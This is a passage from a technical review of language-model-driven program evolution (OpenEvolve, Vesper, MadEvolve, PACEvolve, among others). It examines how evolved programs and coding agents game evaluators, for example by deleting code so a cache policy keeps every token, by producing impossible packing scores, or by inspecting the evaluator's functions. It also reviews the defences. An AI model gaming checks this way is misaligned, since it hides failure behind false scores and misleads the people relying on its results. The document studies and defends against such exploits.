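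In a separate run, one agent got a perfect score on a measure of a known fault without fixing the fault. The main gains seem more genuine, because they carried over to tests the search had not used. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The gain was smaller for the agent from the Polyglot run, which scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. With a newer language model, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of the tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0%.

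Agents in this system could not alter the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, but later designs changed those rules or made more of the system editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. That might favour an exploit even more strongly, since its descendants also score well. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents makes the procedure for self-modification itself editable. An exploit has more ways to persist when agents can edit more of the search.

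### Digital Red Queen: a growing set of opponents

*Digital Red Queen* changes the competition from round to round. Its candidates are programs for Core War, a game in which several programs share one memory and try to crash one another. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, writes and mutates the candidates. Each round uses MAP-Elites to find a program that does well against the champions of earlier rounds, and the winner becomes an opponent in later rounds. The MAP-Elites archive sorts programs by how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they use.

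The researchers first evolved programs against fixed opponents, running a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human-written programs. At least one evolved program could win or draw against 96.3% of the human programs. But the average evolved program could do so against only 27.9% of them, because most had evolved to beat one particular opponent.

A longer list of opponents discourages such specialists because of how battles are scored. A battle of N programs awards N points, spread evenly over its duration and split equally at each moment among the programs still running. If no program crashes, each gets one point. A program that immediately crashes one particular opponent earns two points in a duel. Against ten opponents, if the other nine survive, it earns 11/10, or 1.1 points, and so does each of the nine.

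The main experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written program. The researchers tested the champions against 317 human-written programs that the search had not used. Over the rounds, the champions beat or drew with a growing share of these programs, and one program that the researchers singled out beat or drew with 84.5% of them. Searches that kept ten past champions produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than searches that kept only the last one.

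The researchers compared the champions' behaviour by listing each one's scores against all 317 human programs. These lists became more alike across the 96 runs over the rounds. The researchers also used a language model to convert each champion's code into a list of numbers, and the variation among those lists stayed about the same.

The convergence in behaviour was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the trend suggests that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. It was also convergence between separate runs, so it doesn't show that any one population lost diversity. Diversity within a round was useful, because replacing the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell made the results worse, especially in later rounds. The convergence isn't evidence of an exploit either, since winning is the whole task in Core War and the researchers wanted strategies that work against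 many opponents.

The simulator, however, was the same in every battle. The researchers had to modify it because programs written by the language model exploited unusual cases, such as numbers that grew exponentially. Adding opponents doesn't protect against this kind of flaw. A program that used a simulator bug to crash all ten opponents at once would earn 11 points instead of 1.1, and it would probably beat the 317 human-written programs too.

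### Does it help to have no fixed objective?

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) argues for searching without an objective, because an objective can hide the steps that lead to it. Lehman and Stanley point out that worlds like Tierra have no objective beyond survival and reproduction. They draw on the biologist Michael Lynch and the artificial-life researcher Thomas Miconi, who argue that natural selection can hold back the growth of complexity by eliminating designs that are not yet fit. Ray was blunter in 1991, calling simulations with preset fitness functions "dead ended, not alive". He thought that creatures that evolve freely invent their own fitness functions.

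This is mainly an argument about deception, and the experiments with mazes and obstacle courses support it. Zhang and colleagues extend it to exploits. They take their agent's undeserved perfect score as support for the claim in the OMNI and OMNI-EPIC papers that optimising a numerical measure often leads to undesirable results. Both systems use a language model to judge what people would find interesting.

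Every search, including an open-ended one, has some rule for deciding what survives, and a candidate can satisfy that rule in an unwanted way. Lehman and Stanley partly acknowledge this, saying that a novelty measure, like a fitness function, must suit the domain. In Tierra, programs had to be copied before they were removed, and parasites did this by using other programs' code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-modification could amplify the resulting misalignment from one generation to the next.

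A judge of interestingness is a learned evaluator, so it can have the same weaknesses as the image classifiers and text judges in the previous section. It might score a plain slide lower after a few have appeared, as novelty search does, but then reward a slide with a wave of the arm and another with a spin. A high score for interestingness also doesn't show that the robot is walking.

The reply seems stronger when the designers want a particular result. Ray wanted diversity, so parasites were a welcome discovery and there was no intended solution for them to displace. Engineers who want a walking robot still have to pick one out from what the search produces, and a candidate can exploit an automated test for walking too.

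## Program evolution driven by language models

In Digital Red Queen, a language model wrote and mutated the Core War programs. Many systems now evolve programs this way, because random edits to source code usually break it, whereas a language model can make purposeful changes that leave the program able to run. Most of these systems also use islands, a MAP-Elites archive or both, so they are a practical test of how well those methods handle an exploit.

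### How the loop works

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, evolves short functions for mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve, a later system from the same company, Google DeepMind, can modify whole codebases. OpenEvolve is an open-source system that resembles AlphaEvolve. All three repeat roughly the same steps:

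1. Pick a parent program from one of several islands, usually with a bias toward high scorers.
2. Give a language model the parent, along with a few other programs as examples, and ask for an improved version.
3. Run the new program and score it. In AlphaEvolve, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evaluator is deterministic code that returns a number.
4. Store the program on its parent's island if it earns a place there.
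5. From time to time, copy top programs from one island to another.

The *AlphaEvolve* paper gives few details about how the system stores programs, except that MAP-Elites and island models inspired the design. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes OpenEvolve's storage more fully. Each island has its own MAP-Elites grid, which sorts programs by features such as their length and how much their code differs from other programs.

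The developers of OpenEvolve advertise its separate populations as a way to prevent premature convergence. Archives can also improve an ordinary search. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared MAP-Elites with a plain population in which a new program only had to beat the worst member, and needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. (Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, adds a second agent that rejects exploits, which the next section covers.)

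These islands are often less separate than those in earlier sections. OpenEvolve keeps an archive of the top programs from all islands and sometimes draws on it. Some systems include the best program across all islands as an example in the prompt. A language model can copy an exploit from an example into a program with a different parent, so the exploit can reach an island without migration. Migration rules also vary. In *RankEvolve*, a program can't migrate more than once, but this wouldn't stop its offspring from migrating.

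FunSearch periodically empties the lower-scoring half of its islands and refills them with copies of top programs from the other half. Suppose one of ten islands has an exploit that outscores everything else, and the algorithm refills each empty island from a randomly chosen survivor. The exploit's island always survives, and at the first reset, on average, one of the five refilled islands copies it. The number of islands with the exploit grows from one to about two, four, eight and then ten, so around four resets remove every other lineage.

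### A policy that discarded nothing

CacheCraft, the search from the first section that lost a good program to an exploit, uses OpenEvolve to find ways to save memory in language models. A model stores data about every token (a word or piece of a word) in its prompt, and for a long prompt this data can take up as much memory as the model itself. Each candidate is a short program, or policy, that decides which tokens' data the model discards. In the run that *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes in most detail, policies had to discard the data for 83% of the tokens. The evaluator then tested a small language model on part of RULER, a benchmark that mostly involves finding information in long texts.

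Each policy has two functions. The first gives every token a score, and the second keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. The researchers wanted the search to change only the first. The best policy they found, in a different run, is called FRC, and it scores token t as

score(t) = 0.55 × L(t) + 0.30 × N(t) + 0.15 × H(t)

All three features measure attention, which is how strongly the model draws on one token while processing another. L is the attention the token receives from the end of the prompt, N is the average attention in its neighbourhood, and H is the most attention it receives from any one group of attention heads. FRC scores about 91 on RULER, compared with about 96 for a model that keeps every token.

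The run had 12 islands and lasted 1,500 iterations. Fitness was one quarter of the score on a quick test plus three quarters of the score on a longer one. At iteration 1,073, the best program used FRC's three features with weights of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. A different program took the lead at iteration 1,264.

| | Iteration 1,073 | Iteration 1,264 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test | 90.51 | 96.06 |
| Longer test | 90.70 | 95.61 |
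| Fitness | 90.65 | 95.72 |
| Tokens kept | About 17% | 100% |

In a genuine program, the second function reorders the token positions so that the best k come last, then selects those k with `[-k:]`. The program from iteration 1,264 lacked these five characters, so it returned every position and the model kept every token. The researchers treat the score without compression as an upper bound, so a genuine policy could at best match this exploit's score.

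The researchers had marked the editable part of the code with comments. OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention these markers, and the software accepted edits outside them. A check on the number of tokens should also have caught the exploit. The researchers write in one place that the rules for this run required the right number, and in another that the evaluator didn't enforce this.

The same exploit had appeared in two of four earlier runs of 500 iterations each. The researchers had tried to make these runs more diverse by using more islands, larger populations and, in most runs, a higher temperature, which makes a language model's output more random. The final tests required policies to discard 88% of the tokens, a level at which FRC scores about 85.

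| Islands | Temperature | Reported score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.7 | 28.9 | No repair needed |
| 9 | 1.0 | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 20.6 | No repair needed |
| 12 | 0.9 | 95.6 | 27.0 |

The researchers repaired the two exploits by restoring the missing ending, then tested the programs again. One had a fairly good scoring function and the other a poor one, although both had originally scored 95.6. When a program keeps every token, its scoring function doesn't affect its fitness, so selection can no longer improve that function. Still, the two runs without the exploit ended with scores of only 28.9 and 20.6, so there's no sign that the exploit kept the other two from finding a good solution.

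### Why the archive and islands gave little protection

CacheCraft's grid sorts programs by length and by how much the code in the editable region differs from other code. At iteration 1,264, an edit deleted five characters outside that region. The deletion hardly changed the program's length and had no effect on the difference measure, so an exploit made by this edit alone would almost always land in its parent's cell and replace the parent.

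Like the knee glitch, the exploit could also spread to other cells, because it works with any scoring function, long or short. This is an inference from the archive's rules, because the researchers do not report which programs filled the grid.

A behavioural feature, such as the share of tokens kept, would have put the exploit in its own cell. But if the researchers had thought to measure that share, they could have rejected any program that kept too many tokens.

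The exploit arose on a different island from the program it overtook, so at first the two did not compete for a cell. The 12 islands formed a ring, and copies could reach the farthest island after six exchanges. In the earlier 12-island run, the islands exchanged programs every five generations, so spreading that far would have taken about 30 generations.

The researchers write that the search discarded the program from iteration 1,073. Under the archive's rules, a program loses its cell only to a higher-scoring program in the same cell on the same island. The researchers mention no better genuine program from this run, so the most likely replacement is a migrant copy of the exploit or one of the exploit's descendants. The limit on population size is a less likely cause because it removes the lowest-scoring programs first.

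The good program may instead have kept its cell and only stopped being the best in the run. It could then still have become a parent, although CacheCraft favours fit, recent parents, and the exploit was both. Either way, the search would have returned an exploit, because it returns its highest-scoring program.

The exploit had little time to take over the whole population. About 12% of the programs generated in this run entered the archive. At that rate, about 28 of the 236 programs generated after iteration 1,264 would have entered it, spread over 12 islands. Migration could have added copies, but nobody has published a count of how many programs carried the exploit at the end.

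The researchers planned three such runs, but two stalled before saving any results. The one that finished shows that an exploit can overtake a good program even when the search uses islands and an archive. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether the good program's lineage died out.

### MadEvolve's identical islands

*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) describes a similar system for cosmology. By default, the system has five islands, and every five generations each island copies its top 10% of programs to a neighbour. It also has a MAP-Elites grid and an archive of the highest scorers from all islands.

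In several early runs, all the islands converged on nearly identical programs, and further evolution achieved little. The researchers responded by adjusting how often the islands exchanged programs, how many programs they sent, how the system chose among its language models, and how often it asked for a complete rewrite instead of a small edit. Trial runs of 30 to 50 generations were long enough to reveal the problem. The researchers don't say how similar the programs were or compare runs before and after each change, so it's unclear which adjustment helped.

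Migration could explain the convergence. Even if each island sends programs to only one neighbour, a high-scoring program can reach all five islands within four exchanges, or 20 generations. It can spread even faster through the prompts, because their examples include the best program found on any island.

The researchers describe an exploit as a separate problem. One task was to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe from its distribution today. Fitness was the average correlation between the reconstruction and the truth, with all scales weighted equally. The search found algorithms that gave up a lot of accuracy at large scales for small gains at small scales. With ten ranges of scale, for example, raising the correlation by 0.05 in eight and lowering it by 0.15 in the other two improves the average by 0.01. Cosmologists mainly need the large scales for this task,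 so the resulting algorithms were useless to them.

Li and colleagues added penalties for poor correlation at large scales, which they say effectively eliminated the problem. More diversity would not have fixed it, because the useless algorithms scored higher. Li and colleagues don't say whether the identical islands had converged on useless algorithms or genuine ones.

MadEvolve's grid also uses the score as a feature. This could protect a genuine program, because an exploit with a much higher score lands in a different cell, but only if the score ranges are narrow enough. If CacheCraft's grid had used ranges of ten points, programs that scored 90.7 and 95.7 would have fallen into the same range.

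### Loss of variety without selection

Islands can also become alike because the language model keeps writing the same kind of program, as it did when Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 chains of 300 mutations without selection, using 50 prompts and three starting programs.

In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure that had already appeared. Chains often looped between two programs. Conventional mutation did not narrow the range of structures in this way.

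The number of structures per chain depended heavily on the prompt. It averaged 1.7 with "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" and 140 with "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications". The effect was hard to predict, as prompts with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results. The number also varied by model, from one in some Claude Sonnet 4 chains to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, but each combination of model and prompt had only one chain.

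The programs were in a small language for controlling an agent on a grid, so the results may differ for widely used programming languages. The researchers did not measure how the programs behaved, so a chain with few structures might still contain varied behaviour.

Takeover and this kind of narrowing can both leave a population of similar programs. Researchers could tell the two causes apart by keeping ancestry records or running controls.

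| | Takeover by selection | Narrowing by mutation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ancestry of the similar programs** | A recent shared ancestor | May be separate |
| **If the search ignores scores** | Variety falls only slowly, by chance | Variety still falls |
| **If islands exchange nothing** | Islands converge only if each finds the same solution | Islands can still converge |
| **Possible remedies** | Weaker selection, less migration | A different prompt or model |

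MadEvolve's islands could have become identical because one program's descendants took them over or because selection led each island to the same good solution, and the paper reports no test to tell which. Gurkan and colleagues mention an analysis of LLaMEA, another system that evolves programs, in which separate runs tended to produce programs with similar structures. Descendants from one run can't take over another, but selection may still have led each run to the same good solution.

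CacheCraft provides clearer evidence that mutation can be the bottleneck. The four diversity runs and an earlier run began with a simple scoring function. The three features in FRC were available in all five runs, but the language model never used any of them, so selection had no programs with those features to favour. More islands, larger populations and higher temperatures didn't help.

The researchers then put the names of the three features into the code that the model edits, and a new 500-iteration run reached a score of about 90. The longer run that produced the good program at iteration 1,073 also had these names in its code. Selection seems to have favoured the features once programs used them. Among 621 simple programs from 13 runs, those that gave the features more weight tended to score higher on the quick test (a rank correlation of 0.51).

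MadEvolve also tended to stay close to its starting point. When it began with a standard method for reconstructing the early universe, it raised the correlation from 0.752 to 0.924, but it never found a well-known iterative method that already achieved 0.933. A second run that started from that iterative method reached 0.959.

### When more novelty does not help

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* found that the searches with the most novelty were not the most successful, which is surprising if language models tend to repeat themselves. The study ran searches with 15 language models on eight tasks, such as planning routes, fitting equations and writing rules for packing bins. Each search had 30 generations of ten candidates and picked its parents from the highest-scoring 20%. The study measured a candidate's novelty by its distance from the most similar earlier candidate.

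As noted earlier, frequent improvement predicted the final score much better than novelty did. It also explained about twice as much of the variation in that score as the model's ability to solve the tasks without evolution did. The most successful searches concentrated on a shrinking region of possible solutions and made frequent small improvements there. Novel candidates made an improvement more likely only when the population was already concentrated in this way.

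To test whether these small improvements mattered, the researchers replaced some of the candidates with ones from a second model that had similar initial ability but was worse at improving on parents. As the second model's share grew, results worsened sharply for route planning and bin packing, and less consistently for a task of improving prompts. This supports their explanation, but the two models may have differed in other ways.

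These findings are compatible with those of Gurkan and colleagues because a small improvement often leaves a program's structure unchanged. In the run that produced FRC, evolution changed only the weights, from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, which added about 0.2 points. A count of structures would show no variety, although the search had made progress.

The two studies also measured different things. For equations and packing rules, *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* compared candidates' outputs, so two programs with the same structure could count as far apart. Its models were given scores to improve on, whereas the models in the mutation chains were not. Its searches were also short, at about 300 candidates each, and most improvements came early. A search that refines one structure may do well for the first 300 candidates but stop improving in a longer search.

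Concentrating on the highest scorers works well if they are close to the intended solution, as in the route-planning task, where fitness directly measured route length. If the highest scorer is an exploit, the same behaviour would lead a search to refine it. A preference for small edits does not prevent exploits either, since CacheCraft's exploit required deleting only five characters.

### PACEvolve's response to stalled searches

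In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) noticed that if a search didn't find a good solution early, it rarely found one later. They suspect that the history of past attempts in the prompt leads the model to propose similar ideas.

PACEvolve therefore stores general ideas separately from the experiments that test them. It drops ideas that keep failing, but records them so that the search doesn't waste time on them again. It also returns an island to an earlier state when progress stalls, and removes the later history from the prompt. To detect a stall, it measures the gap between the island's best score and a target:

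progress = (previous gap − new gap) / previous gap

momentum = β × previous momentum + (1 − β) × progress

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly momentum changes. When momentum falls below a threshold, the system either backtracks or copies from another island. It tends to backtrack if the island is the most successful, and to copy if another island has made more progress.

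Yan and colleagues tested this by having each system recover the equation of an oscillator from data, in ten runs of 1,000 iterations. The table gives the error as a power of ten, so −6 means a tenth of the error of −5. ShinkaEvolve is another system that evolves programs.

| System | Best run | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| CodeEvolve | −7.26 | −4.97 | −3.99 |
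| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
| PACEvolve, two islands | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

With two islands, PACEvolve's typical error was about a fifth of OpenEvolve's. The researchers also added PACEvolve's components one at a time. Managing the prompt's history improved the average and the best runs, but the worst runs still made little progress. Backtracking eliminated those poor runs but made the best ones slightly worse. Adaptive copying between islands then improved the average again.

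They also evolved 16 programs for graphics processors. PACEvolve with two islands matched or beat OpenEvolve on 15 of them, ShinkaEvolve on 14, and CodeEvolve on 14. Each system ran only once per program, so chance may explain some of these differences.

The system backtracks when progress stalls, but an exploit looks like progress when it first appears. In CacheCraft's long run, the step from 90.65 to 95.72 would have closed 54% of the gap to a target of 100. If β is 0.9, the threshold is 0.01 and momentum starts at zero, momentum would jump to 0.054 and take 17 generations without further improvement to fall below the threshold. The system might then return the exploit's island to a state from before the exploit, which would bring back the lineages it had displaced.

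The other islands could be worse off. Suppose one island has the exploit, another has the good program, and both started with a score of 20. The first has closed 95% of the gap to its target score and the second 88%. If the second island stalled, the system would favour copying from the first, because it has made more progress and both are close to the target. The exploit would then spread to the island that had the good program.

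Yan and colleagues did not test PACEvolve with a known exploit in the population. For the GPU programs, they modified the benchmark's script to prevent reward hacking.

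## Keeping exploits out of the breeding population

Niching, archives and islands change how candidates compete but leave the evaluator's scores unchanged. Engineers can instead change the evaluation so that an exploit scores poorly or cannot breed. If the first robot that slides instead of walking leaves no offspring, it has no descendants to take over the population. Either approach requires a way to distinguish sliding from walking while the search is still running.

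Researchers in evolutionary robotics met this problem early, because a controller that exploits a simulator often fails on a real robot.

### Noise that changes between trials

Random noise in a simulator can spoil exploits that depend on perfect precision. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) with the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They evolved neural networks in simulation to avoid obstacles or to drive toward a lamp. They used three noise levels: none, the amount measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. They ran each combination of task and noise level five times, copied the evolved networks to the real robot, and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

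| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance, average mark out of 10 | Light seeking, average mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The experimenters gave the marks themselves, and each average covers only five networks, but two of the failures show what went wrong. Without noise, one network always turned exactly ninety degrees, which let the simulated robot circle the arena forever. The real robot's turns were never exact, and it ran into objects on its blind side. With double noise, another network came to depend on random fluctuations in the simulator, which regularly pushed both light sensor readings over the threshold for driving forward. When the real robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly below that threshold, so it jittered from side to side.

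Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, attributes the second failure to the extra noise being present in every trial, so that a network could rely on it. The method gives each candidate several trials and changes the simulator between them. Features with no basis in reality vary so widely that a controller can do well in every trial only by ignoring them, while features modelled on reality vary by roughly as much as the model may be wrong.

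The simulator can then be very crude. In one task, a Khepera drove down the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn toward that side at the junction. Jakobi's simulation had no junction. It moved the robot from one straight corridor to the middle of another, facing a wall. Behind the robot was more wall, where a real maze would have the opening of the first corridor. The simulation therefore gave sensors pointing there high values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest. The corridors were 13 to 23 cm wide, the first was 40 to 60 cm long, and the robot started up to 22.5 degrees off course. Jakobi reports that controllers that were reliable in simulation behaved very robustly on the real robot. So did controllers for a second robot, which had to steer toward a triangle and ignore a square.

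The engineers could apply this to the sliding robot by varying how hard the simulator pushes a foot out of the floor. They would first have to suspect that this force was unrealistic, and Jakobi calls identifying such features the hardest part of the method. With too much variation, no reliable controller evolves.

An exploit that works only occasionally will usually rank lower if the evaluator takes the median of its trials instead of the average. A slide that covers forty metres when it works and nothing when it fails has a higher average than a ten-metre walk if it works in more than a quarter of trials. The unreliable Q\*bert exploit kept by far the highest average in the same way, and a median would have ranked it much lower. The bug worked in 8 of 30 test games, so the median of three games would reflect it about 18% of the time, and the median of nine games about 6%. *Let the Barbarians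 In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends medians for noisy evaluators in program evolution. Neither noise nor medians help against an exploit that works in every trial.

### Predicting which behaviours will transfer

Testing every candidate on a real robot would expose simulator exploits directly, but it is slow. Jakobi cites a search on a real Khepera that took 65 hours to complete 100 generations.

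Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) evolved walking controllers for a four-legged robot with eight joints, using only a few real tests. The algorithm estimated how much each controller's behaviour would differ between simulation and reality, and selected for both a high simulated score and a small estimated difference. It found efficient gaits that also worked on the robot. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, argue that the two selection goals conflict because the best solutions in simulation often exploit phenomena that the simulator models badly. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe the estimate as a function that maps a candidate's descriptor to a transferability score.

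Suppose the slider covers forty metres in simulation and one in reality, while the walker covers ten and nine. The slider has the better score, but its gap is 39 metres and the walker's is one, so neither dominates the other and both can survive. The walker's advantage doesn't shrink as more walkers appear, as a novelty reward would. However, sliders that cover twenty or thirty metres in simulation, with gaps of 19 and 29, are not dominated either, so sliders could take most of the places. The engineers could prevent this by barring any robot with an estimated gap above, say, three metres.

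The descriptor limits how accurate the estimate can be. If a gentle slider has almost the same descriptor as a walker, the algorithm will predict nearly the same gap for both until someone tests the slider.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) combines these transfer estimates with novelty search and local competition to collect many walking gaits in one run. Cully and colleagues filled their archive in simulation and tested gaits on the real robot afterwards. Estimating transfer during the search can stop an exploit before it displaces other solutions.

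### Vesper's filter

Program searches usually have no physical robot to compare with, but a language model can read a program and judge whether it cheats. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada built a filter of this kind into Vesper, described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. Their task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358.

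A coding agent writes each program, and an evaluator scores it. A second agent, which runs on a cheaper model, then reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. A program flagged as an exploit cannot become a parent.

Without this filter, Vesper's selection rule would give an exploit a large advantage. Vesper has five islands with at most five programs each. It draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of an island, which is a single program. The other four share the remaining 30%, or 7.5% each. An exploit in first place therefore gets 70% of its island's draws, regardless of the size of its lead.

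Suppose every offspring of an exploit inherits it and replaces a genuine program. The chance of drawing an exploit as the parent starts at 70% and rises by 7.5 percentage points with each new copy. The expected number of offspring until the exploit fills the island is

1/0.70 + 1/0.775 + 1/0.85 + 1/0.925 ≈ 5

Neighbouring islands exchange top programs after every 50 new programs, so the exploit could reach all five islands within 100 new programs. Runs with the stronger model produced several hundred programs.

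The researchers tested two models, with and without access to a database of past attempts. Each condition had two runs and a budget of 40 million tokens per run. The table shows the best valid score from either run and the average number of programs.

| Model and database access | Programs flagged | Best valid score, with filter / without | Programs per run, with filter / without |
|---|---|---|---|
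| Stronger, no database | 7.8% | 2.63599 / 2.63599 | 338 / 452 |
| Stronger, database | 16.6% | 2.63110 / 2.63599 | 568 / 742 |
| Weaker, no database | 0% | 2.62721 / 2.63586 | 101 / 110 |
| Weaker, database | 0% | 2.61232 / 2.63598 | 87 / 90 |

Without the filter, the stronger model's highest raw scores were above 10^10. The researchers removed scores above 3 before reporting the best valid ones.

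A geometric bound is enough to identify such a score as false, without a language model. The circles' areas add up to at most 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. One line in the evaluator could have rejected any higher score during the search. Reading the code is more useful against subtler exploits, such as circles that overlap slightly, whose scores could fall between 2.636 and 2.88.

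The paper concludes that more capable models produce more exploits, which fits the table, although the table compares only two models. Access to files seems to matter too. Vesper's agents worked in a repository that included the evaluation code, while OpenEvolve gave the model no access to files. When the stronger model wrote programs for OpenEvolve, its best raw score was 2.54142 from about 1,500 programs per run, so none of the impossible scores appeared.

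### Did the filter improve the search?

The scores do not support the paper's claim that the stronger model's search did better with the filter than without it. Without database access, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the filter. In the other three comparisons, the search did worse with the filter, though with two runs per condition, chance could explain these differences.

The filter could still be useful, because this task left little room for it to improve the score. A score of 2.63599 is already slightly above AlphaEvolve's result. In runs without database access, the stronger model reached AlphaEvolve's level after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of the budget, so an unfiltered search could have found its best packing before an exploit took over. The coding agents may also have removed exploits while rewriting programs. The paper does not report when the exploits appeared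 or how many programs inherited them.

The filter uses part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with the filter on. The weaker model produced 3–8% fewer, and its runs had no exploits to remove.

A more informative experiment would use an exploit that scores only slightly higher than the best valid program, so a simple score limit could not catch it. The researchers could then count its descendants with and without the filter and check whether the valid lineages survive.

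### Checking outputs and limiting edits

Many exploits break a rule that the designers assumed but the evaluator did not enforce. Cheng and colleagues found several when they used OpenEvolve and two similar tools on ten problems in computer systems. One task was to spread a language model's "experts", separate parts of the model that handle different inputs, evenly over several processors. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight, so the researchers required at least one copy of every expert. CacheCraft's researchers similarly added a check on the number of tokens.

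Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives AlphaEvolve users a list of more general checks:

- Reject programs that use certain Python features, such as `eval`, `inspect` or `os`.
- Confirm that the code outside the editable block has not changed.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably stored the answer.
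- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see.

Some of these checks would probably have stopped exploits described in earlier sections. The second would have caught CacheCraft's missing five characters. A ban on `inspect` and similar tools might have stopped the CloudCast programs that searched the running process for the evaluator's functions. None of the checks would have helped MadEvolve, whose useless algorithms were ordinary code that did well on a badly weighted measure. For such cases, Google Cloud recommends adjusting the sub-score weights over two or three trial runs.

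*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a critique agent for AlphaEvolve users that reviews each planned experiment, before the search starts, for patterns known to cause exploits. The agent effectively identified common ones, but exploits still often emerged once evolution began.

Designers can also limit what the language model may change. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make limited edits. In a task that assigned models to processors, one rewritten program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running. In CloudCast, where the model was supposed to improve only the choice of routes, rewritten programs left out some of the data and appeared to cut costs by 90%. The researchers don't report how many exploits occurred in each mode.

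Limited edits would reportedly have protected the memory limit, because it can sit outside the editable block. But *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* notes that OpenEvolve does not enforce the block's boundaries for such edits, so it is still necessary to compare the code outside the block, as Google Cloud advises.

Small edits may also narrow the search. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) measured how many changed lines only brought back an earlier line with different numbers. On one programming problem, the share was 20% when a model submitted edits and 2% when the same model wrote complete programs. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety. They would first remove any code that doesn't need to change during the search.

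### Held-out tests

A program can follow every rule and still fit only the cases the evaluator uses. Google Cloud recommends fixed random seeds, which give each program the same test every time. This prevents lucky scores, but it contradicts Jakobi's advice and lets a program rely on details of those particular cases. Google Cloud also recommends testing the winners on held-out data after the search.

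Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs of four program-evolving systems in a dataset called EvoTrace. In some runs, the systems worked on problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, using public tests. The researchers later scored the leading programs on the private tests that AtCoder uses for its rankings. The table gives the change in contest rating points from the starting program to the final one for three of the ten problems.

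| Problem | EvoX | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest 24 | 0 | Not scored | +1,606 | −1,610 |
| Contest 27 | −45 | −489 | −69 | +30 |
| Contest 46 | 0 | 0 | −1,995 | 0 |

In 9 of 30 cases, the public score rose but private performance fell, so the search ended with a worse program than it started with. Six of the nine losses were below 70 points, and some of those may mean little. The other three are the large losses in the table. The two results for contest 24 also show that the same problem can lead to real progress in one search and a misleading score gain in another.

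Once held-out results help decide which programs breed, they are part of the fitness function and the search can adapt to them too.

Held-out tests also miss exploits that work on any input. CacheCraft's exploit kept every token, so it would have done well on any set of questions. Reading the code can reveal such an exploit. According to *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting exploits by coding agents, Gabor and colleagues found in 2025 that language-model judges detected such cheating better than held-out tests did.

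### False alarms and exploits of the checker

Every check can also reject valid solutions, and unusual ones are probably most at risk. Babak Hodjat's evolved routing rules looked too small to work, so a judge reading them might well have flagged them. In Cheng and colleagues' work, the best program for distributing experts took 1.51 milliseconds, while the starting program took 693. A time check that rejected anything more than a hundred times faster than the starting program would have removed it. One of their best transaction schedulers uses random sampling, so it might fail a test that requires identical outputs from two runs unless the evaluator fixes the random seed.

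How often Vesper's filter makes this mistake is unknown, because the paper does not compare its flags with human judgements.

Repairing a suspicious program can be better than discarding it, since one of CacheCraft's exploits contained a fairly good scoring function. Repair can also help programs that fail for ordinary reasons. Cheng and colleagues added an automatic retry to OpenEvolve, which turned a program that had timed out after 600 seconds into one that ran in 2.6 seconds and was the best of its run.

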